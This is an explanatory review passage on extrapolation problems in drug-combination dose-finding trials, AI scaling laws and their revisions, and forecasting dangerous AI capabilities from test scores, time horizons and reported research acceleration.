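Chen and colleagues extended this work to a proposed trial of three drugs in children with cancer, which had 12 combinations, 148 possible orderings and a target of 0.25. In one scenario, 16 of the orderings qualified. With all 148 orderings, the success rate reached 100 percent at 1,000 patients. Using only the 16 gave the same long-run result and a success rate about 10 percentage points higher in small trials. Using only the 132 that did not qualify kept the success rate near 20 percent, however many patients the trial enrolled.

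They also simulated 60 patients in 12 scenarios. One list of four orderings had no qualifying ordering in three of the scenarios. Trials using that list found the MTD 45.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 51.7 to 54.4 percent for lists that covered all 12 scenarios. In the worst scenario, the rate was 14.0 percent with the incomplete list and 35.9 percent with all 148 orderings. But eight orderings chosen to cover every possibility reached only 26.0 percent in that scenario, and the incomplete list did better than the full set of 148 in each of the first three scenarios.

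Even a qualifying ordering can require a very large number of patients to prevail. In one scenario, one of the four orderings on the defective list qualified, but the success rate reached 100 percent only at five million patients. The other three orderings placed the MTD eleventh of twelve, which made it hard to reach.

### Averaging over orderings

Selecting one ordering also discards the uncertainty about the others. *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* (Kovačević, Chen and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) averages the risk estimates over all the listed orderings, weighting each ordering by its posterior probability.

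Their main concern was that selecting a single ordering can move the estimates in a direction that no clinician would accept. In one simulated trial with a target of 0.40, the two leading orderings after 11 patients had posterior probabilities of 0.191 and 0.188. The twelfth patient received A1B2 and had no DLT. This should have lowered the estimated risk at both A1B2 and A2B2, since A2B2 is the riskier of the two under every ordering. Instead, the result changed which ordering was ahead, and the estimate at A2B2 rose from 0.49 to 0.56. With averaging over the orderings, it fell from 0.52 to 0.50.

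Kovačević and colleagues compared selection with averaging in 24 scenarios on a four-by-four grid, with 60 patients, a target of 0.30 and six orderings. Averaging raised the share of trials that found an MTD by 5.2 percentage points on average and by up to 10.7 points. The share that recommended a combination with a risk above 0.33 fell by 4.9 points. In 21 of the scenarios, at least 90 percent of trials using selection had one or more illogical changes of this kind. With averaging, the highest share in any scenario was about 3 percent.

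Averaging did slightly worse than selection in the scenario where every combination was safer than the target, probably because it escalates more cautiously. It recommended a combination with a risk between 0.20 and 0.30 in 84.7 percent of trials, compared with 85.6 percent for selection. Averaging's advantage also shrank on smaller grids. Unlike selection, it can produce an illogical change when the leading ordering stays the same.

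In 2011, Wages and colleagues had suggested choosing a combination by weighted vote, with each ordering's recommendation weighted by that ordering's posterior probability. In the new simulations, voting found an MTD about 5 percentage points less often than averaging the risks, perhaps because a vote does not reflect how close the other combinations were to the target.

Averaging the risks can produce an ordering that isn't on the list, so it can partly make up for a missing one. For example, the usual six orderings differ on whether A3B1 or A1B3 comes before the middle combination, and averaging may place both after it. Kovačević and colleagues found no consistent link between the advantage of averaging and the number of correct orderings on the list.

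They proved results about illogical changes on a two-by-two grid. They did not prove that averaging converges to the MTD, and the earlier two-by-two example suggests that it need not. Once nearly all patients are at A1B2, the estimated risk at the MTD is 0.25 under the correct ordering and 0.54 under the wrong one. The average is close enough to the target for the trial to move to the MTD only if the correct ordering has at least 49 percent of the weight. If early results at A1B1 have pushed its weight below that, the trial stays at A1B2, where new results no longer change the weights.

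## Scaling laws for AI and where they have broken, 2020 to 2026

AI developers face a similar problem when they use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from small training runs.

### What developers fit

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log q over a text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss depends mainly on the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of training tokens D. The training compute C is about 6ND arithmetic operations for the usual kind of language model.

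Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of parameters, data or compute, as long as the other factors do not limit performance. Their formula for parameters is L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Under this formula the loss would approach zero as the model grows, which is impossible because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually but saw no sign of this in their data.

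Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A / N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on too little data.

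For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14 percent for the correct next token. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens with about as much compute. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99, so the smaller model should perform better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model and called it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6 percent on a broad test of exam questions, against 60.0 percent for Gopher.

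### Two laws with different advice

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent at about 0.5, which means making the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times larger. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the two exponents give model sizes that differ by a factor of about eight.

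The error wasted computation. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two laws directly by training a model of about the size each law predicted to be best for 10^21 operations. The model based on their law had 2.80 billion parameters and reached a lower loss than the one based on the earlier law, which had 4.74 billion.

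They suspected the cause was the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so the loss measured early in a run was higher than a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except where noted. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains.

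| Set-up | Exponent for model size | R² | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit the learning rate's decline to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with no decline | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

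(The first exponent should be compared with the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before a correction for batch size, the amount of data per training step. The correction lowered it to 0.73.)

Lowering the learning rate during training made little difference, and the last set-up reached Hoffmann's exponent without it. The other three changes mattered more and mainly affected small models. Leaving out the last layer missed about 10 percent of the compute for the larger models but about 90 percent for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models, so those models needed extra data to get past it. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, and made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

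Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process. By Pearce and Song's formula, these make up about 83 percent of a model with one million other parameters, but under 5 percent of one with a billion. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range, assuming that Hoffmann's formula was exactly true, and left out the embedding parameters. The best-fitting exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which estimates of the constants they used. They then trained five models with fewer than five million parameters each, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

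The two teams disagree about how much of the gap the counting explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to counting, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments counting accounts for 0.13 of a total change of 0.34. But they agree on the kind of error. With embeddings left out, the relation between compute and the best model size is not a power law for small models, although a power law fits it well over a limited range. The experimental set-up therefore made the formula wrong, and the good fit did not reveal the error. In the table above, the misleading first law has a slightly higher R² than the corrected last one.

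### An error in the improved law

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways. Two used the best models at each level of compute directly, and the third used the fitted formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the third method by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of points in a published figure.

The published formula did not fit these data, and most of the misfit came from rounding. The estimate of β was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 raises the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The unrounded constants fitted much better, but still clearly worse than the best fit, because the fitting program had stopped too early. One of the original lead authors confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues' new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β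 = 0.3658.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from published constants | Loss from unrounded constants | Loss from new fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The unrounded constants and the new fit agree on the small model's predicted loss, but their predictions differ by 0.05 at Chinchilla's size and by 0.10 at 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Most of the difference at the largest scale comes from E, the lower limit on loss, which no training run comes close to.

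The new fit also changed the advice on model size. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, as the other two methods had, while the original constants imply about 70. Chinchilla was therefore a good model even though one of the three analyses supporting it was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. In their new fit, the exponent is 0.51, with an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide.

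The formula may still have the wrong shape, even with the new constants. Hoffmann and colleagues saw that the best loss for a given amount of compute follows a curve on logarithmic scales, so small models lead to different predictions than larger ones. They did not model this curvature, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

Developers have since moved away from the ratio of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers who expect heavy use often train one on far more data than the ratio suggests.

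### How much the fitting method matters

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found such problems hard to check. Only 28 of the papers described how they fitted the curve, and only 19 shared their analysis code. Most did not meaningfully test their law, and only 13 had trained models with more than two billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how far a law can be extrapolated.

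Li and colleagues also refitted Hoffmann's formula to three sets of training runs, and every choice they varied affected the result. For large budgets, the fitted law put the best ratio of tokens to parameters below 18 when they used only runs with ratios of at most 18, and above 22 when they used only runs with ratios of at least 22. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that started at Hoffmann's published constants ended very close to them, although a wider search found a better fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of constants fit equally well, the set a researcher gets depends on the search program.

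Using a single ratio for all runs also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from N and how much from D. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, for example, the two always rise together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) measured the effect by fitting laws to runs with one ratio and predicting runs with others. For Hoffmann's formula, the typical error was 0.242, although the fit implied a standard deviation of only 0.048. For Kaplan's formula, the figures were 0.366 and 0.049. The usual error bars reflect noise in the data but not errors from a wrong formula or a poor choice of runs.

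Even with good coverage, predictions become less accurate the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula fits the original data well overall, but predicts less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grows. A closer fit does not always improve extrapolation much. In one comparison, *Skaling* (2026) found that a new formula roughly halved the error within the range of the data but reduced the error far outside it by only 6 percent. With a different selection of runs, the new formula reduced the far error from 9.8 to 1.6, so the benefit depends heavily on which runs are available.

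### Curves with breaks

Some scaling curves change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that consist of several power laws joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c_0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c_1 × f).

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or data. The constants have these meanings:

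- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows.
- b sets the overall height of the curve.
- c_0 is the slope before the break, on logarithmic scales.
- c_1 is the change in slope at the break.
- d is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- f sets how gradual the break is, with smaller values making it sharper.

Each further break adds another factor in brackets with its own c, d and f. If a slope changes sign, the curve can also show performance getting worse before it improves again, which a single power law cannot describe.

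Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to results at smaller scales and predicting results at larger ones. Theirs was the most accurate on 69 percent of image classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, while the next best was the most accurate on 14 and 10 percent. On a few image tasks, though, their formula's error was much larger than a plain power law's. In most of their examples, the fitted data already included the region around a break.

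Data from before a sharp break contain almost no sign of it. The table compares the error on a curve whose slope changes by c_1 = 0.4 at the break with the error on the same curve without a break, taking a = 0.

| Scale | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way to the break | 3.7% lower | 0.00008% lower |
| Halfway to the break | 15% lower | 0.25% lower |
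| At the break | 24% lower | 5% lower |
| Ten times past the break | 62% lower | 60% lower |

Both breaks eventually have a large effect, but random differences between training runs would easily hide the sharp break until the scale is close to where it occurs.

Caballero and colleagues found the same limit in an experiment. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the later results only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed data up to 415 examples, almost exactly where the break occurs. They concluded that nobody can currently extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

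Later researchers have also adopted curves with breaks for ordinary training loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits language model loss with the sum of two power laws and a floor, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) tests a one-break curve for models that predict a robot's surroundings. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that a single best-fit curve does not show how uncertain an extrapolation is, and proposes a Bayesian method. Such a method can allow for a break that has not happened yet, but the data contain little information about it, so the width of the forecast then depends mostly on the prior.

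### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known success of scaling laws is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was very accurate.

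The prediction for programming problems, which used models with up to a thousandth of the compute, was more selective. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because a small model may almost never solve a hard problem, which makes its success rate too low to measure. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate in each group before training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the predictions for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

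These predictions are strong evidence because OpenAI made them in advance, for a model trained with far more compute than the models used in the fit. But the case was favourable, because the company had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales. Outsiders cannot repeat the fit because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or compute.

The trend reversed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, after seeing examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they learned to judge bets by their outcomes, but GPT-4 did much better. Extrapolating the earlier scores would have wrongly suggested a further decline, even though the loss fell as predicted. An accurate scaling law for the loss is therefore not enough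 to forecast particular abilities.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Developers now follow this first stage of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Success rates cannot rise above 100 percent, so a power law is a poor choice here. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead uses an S-shaped curve,

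R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the success rate after compute C, R_0 is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The fits usually leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time, because including the earliest results makes them less stable.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions up to twice the fitted compute were highly reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning.

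A good fit is not enough to choose between the two curves. For example, suppose the success rate starts at 20 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent, B is 1, and training has brought the success rate to 50 percent, halfway between the two. A straight line with the same slope at that point predicts 60.4 percent after doubling the compute, and the S-shaped curve predicts 60.0 percent. With ten times the compute, the predictions are 85 and 75 percent. With a hundred times the compute, the line reaches an impossible 119 percent, while the S-shaped curve stays just below its ceiling. The ceiling matters most for a long-range forecast, but most training runs stop before it can be seen in the data.

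Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in two game environments and accurately predicted results at up to 100 times more compute. Elo scores, which rate players by relative strength, were much more predictable than average game scores. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute. These laws may not carry over to language models, whose tasks and rewards are far more varied.

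Developers can also give a trained model more compute when it answers, usually by letting it reason for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which longer reasoning made models do worse. On older tasks where larger models had done worse, including Hindsight Neglect, longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, and most of the models tested got Hindsight Neglect almost entirely right. A trend measured as training compute grows is therefore a poor guide to how longer reasoning will affect the same model.

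## Forecasting dangerous capabilities near a threshold, 2022 to 2026

A developer can correctly forecast that a model's loss will be, say, 1.94 and still not know whether the model will cross a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

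To predict danger from compute, a forecaster has to predict the loss from the compute, a test score from the loss, and the harm outside the test from the score, and each step can introduce errors.

The link from compute to loss is the most reliable, but even small errors in the loss can matter. The two fits to the Chinchilla runs differed by 0.05 in predicted loss at Chinchilla's size. An increase of 0.05 in the loss makes a typical ten-token passage 39 percent less probable.

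The link from loss to test score is weaker. The loss averages over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may depend on only a tiny part of that text. Developers also train the model further with reinforcement learning and give it tools and time to reason, which can raise its scores without changing the loss curve.

At the last link, the test may be easier than the real task if, for example, the simulated company has no security staff. It may be harder if a real attacker would have more money and patience than the testers.

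### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as done only if a model gets all ten right. If the model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, the pass rate is q^10.

| Success rate per step (q) | Pass rate for the whole task (%) | Chance that 20 attempts all fail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 56 |
| 0.8 | 10.7 | 10 |
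| 0.9 | 34.9 | 0.02 |

A smooth rise in q from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the pass rate from about 3 to 35 percent. Before that rise, testers who make 20 attempts will probably see no success, and they can't tell whether q is 0.5 or 0.7. Small errors in forecasting q also produce larger errors in the forecast pass rate. If a forecaster expects q to be 0.90, plus or minus 0.05, the pass rate could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

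Real tasks rarely have equally hard steps. A task with nine steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time and one that succeeds 3 percent of the time also has a pass rate of about 3 percent, although the average step success rate is 89 percent. If a new model did the hard step as reliably as the other nine, it would pass 90 percent of the time. This jump would have been hard to predict from the average step success rate, which was already high.

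The pass rate also depends on what the testers allow. If the model can notice a failed step and retry it once, q rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and the pass rate rises from 3 to 39 percent, with no further training.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It concluded that nobody can predict such abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". If dangerous abilities are emergent, a series of harmless small models is no evidence that the next, larger one will be harmless.

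Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates the jump. They rescored models of the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when only a completely correct answer counted, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong symbols in each answer. A much larger set of test questions showed that even the small models got some answers completely right. The mathematics is the same as in the ten-step example, with each symbol of the answer as a step.

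"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) found that over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The paper also showed that choosing a metric with a cutoff could make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models.

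This explains many jumps convincingly, but it doesn't make them harmless. An intruder who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to reach a company's data doesn't get the data. If harm requires the whole task, the relevant measure is the all-or-nothing pass rate, which does rise from 3 to 35 percent.

The reply helps forecasting, though, because testers can measure q long before the pass rate becomes visible. This works only if they know the steps and can score each one, which is easier for arithmetic than for an open-ended attack, where working out the steps is part of the task. A better metric doesn't always help, either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent" after the metric was changed.

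### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve well-known multiple-choice tests. They found that each stage in calculating a model's final score from the probability that it gives the correct answer weakened the relation with compute, even though multiple-choice tests look like an easy case because they have no chain of steps.

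Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the rest going to text that is neither option. The model ranks the correct option first, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.91 to 3.22, as a scaling law might predict, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, we would also need to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which the usual scaling laws don't cover.

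Lourie and colleagues asked how often predictions from loss to task score hold at all. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether performance followed a simple curve,

y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where y is the score or error on the task, x is a measure of the model's loss on a reference text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. In the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly after a long flat stretch.

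Some of these failures are more dangerous than others. If results are noisy or have no trend, a forecaster at least knows there is no basis for a forecast. A long flat stretch before a sudden improvement gives no more warning than a sharp break does, and it looks like good evidence that models can't do the task.

A trend that fits well in one laboratory may not hold in another. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them followed a different trend there. On one test of common sense, performance rose and then fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On another test, the trend disappeared only because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show it. Changing the reference text could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better results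 on a task.

Lourie and colleagues note that their data come from only two projects and that better methods may make these predictions more reliable. Their count also concerns individual tasks, whereas Gadre and colleagues had predicted the average error over a set of tasks quite well, using experiments with a twentieth of the compute. Irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel in an average, but a capability threshold usually concerns one particular ability, so its irregularities do not cancel out.

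### How far ahead forecasts have worked

Some forecasts have done much better than these counts suggest. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used test scores from about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few numbers per model explained most of the differences in scores. Within a family of models, these numbers rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so the method fits a separate line for each. It then models the score on a harder task as an S-shaped function of the same numbers.

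"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to models trained with at most about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model. It then used them to predict the performance of stronger models, such as the largest Llama 2 model, which took ten times as much compute. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed the predicted curves. The paper also used GPT-4's scores on ordinary tests to predict how well it would work as an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools.

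That is useful for a developer who has a new model and can't test every dangerous ability directly. But the GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's own scores, so the model had to exist already. To predict a model's abilities before it is trained, a forecaster has to assume how efficiently the model's family turns compute into ability, which nobody knows in advance for a new family.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used small models that fail at a task to predict when larger ones would succeed. They briefly trained the small models on examples of the task. With this training, success began in smaller models, and more examples moved the starting point further. They measured how the starting point shifted with the number of examples, then extrapolated to zero examples to estimate where models without this training would begin to succeed. On four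 standard tests, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models with up to four times more compute would have the ability.

A fourfold increase in compute is a short range for a forecast, and the method worked only in some cases. But it can give a warning while ordinary small models still perform no better than chance, which is the dangerous situation. That range would be enough for a developer that tests at least once in every fourfold increase in compute.

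The longest extrapolation, in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), spanned four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. Meta first predicted the probability its largest model would give to the correct answers on a science test, then converted this into a score using results from small models and the older Llama 2 models. In the same year, Bhagia and colleagues predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, using small models that took about 1 percent of the compute of the large ones.

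Krajewski and colleagues (2025) fitted task scores directly to compute, without first predicting the loss. They found that this extrapolated better than the two-stage method, whose errors compound. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and were trained on up to 350 billion tokens. That is at most about a thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3's largest model, so the result needs confirmation at larger scales.

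All these successful predictions were for tests on which small models already give some usable signal, and most were for multiple-choice questions or short answers. None predicted that a model that did not yet exist would have a dangerous ability requiring a long series of actions.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tracked how the length of tasks that models can complete changes over time rather than with compute. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but the model itself may take more or less time.

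METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model six times on each. It then fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success,

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on half-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 73 seconds. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

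Even the 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over a mixture of tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task are therefore far from independent, so running a model 50 times won't necessarily turn a low average success rate into a likely success.

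From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year). An exponential curve fitted these data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown and because, as with reinforcement learning, early data barely constrain the level at which such a curve flattens.

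The trend then became steeper. Measured on the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the horizon had grown about tenfold a year since 2024. Extrapolating the older trend would have given a horizon a third of the actual length after one year and a ninth after two. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, including METR's horizon, and linked it to models trained to reason before they answer. This new training method, which the earlier data could not reveal, seems to have caused the acceleration.

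The exact pace is uncertain. METR (2026) reports that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the set includes, and that it timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the other times. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the point estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older tasks.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to test the most capable models. When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From GPT-5's level in August 2025, tenfold annual growth would have reached 16 hours around June 2026, while doubling every seven months would have taken until spring 2027. Writing for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities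 relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore lose a reliable measure of a capability as models approach the threshold.

### A change of pace at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing about 15 of its employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The time horizon had already begun to grow faster before that earlier period, so this would be a further acceleration.

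The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As with scaling laws, the interval from a single analysis understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

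A forecast also depends on whether the pace of progress changed or models made a one-off jump. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and a threshold is 40 points away. A jump of 5 points brings the crossing forward from four years to three and a half, while doubling the pace brings it forward to two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that data from the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. If so, an outsider with only public data would have had good reason to infer a single jump and would have been wrong.

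Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of it, so a forecast based only on compute would probably have missed most of the acceleration. This is also harder to forecast than an ordinary break in a trend, because the ability being forecast now affects how fast the trend rises.

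Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The main interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, excludes that forecast, but the range across different analyses does not. Outsiders can't determine whether the forecast was too low, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster.

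Even before anyone extrapolated, it was hard to tell whether existing models had crossed a threshold, including for those who saw the private data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up of its research at "not yet" a factor of 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

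### The hardest simulated network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the sharpest measured change of 2026. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

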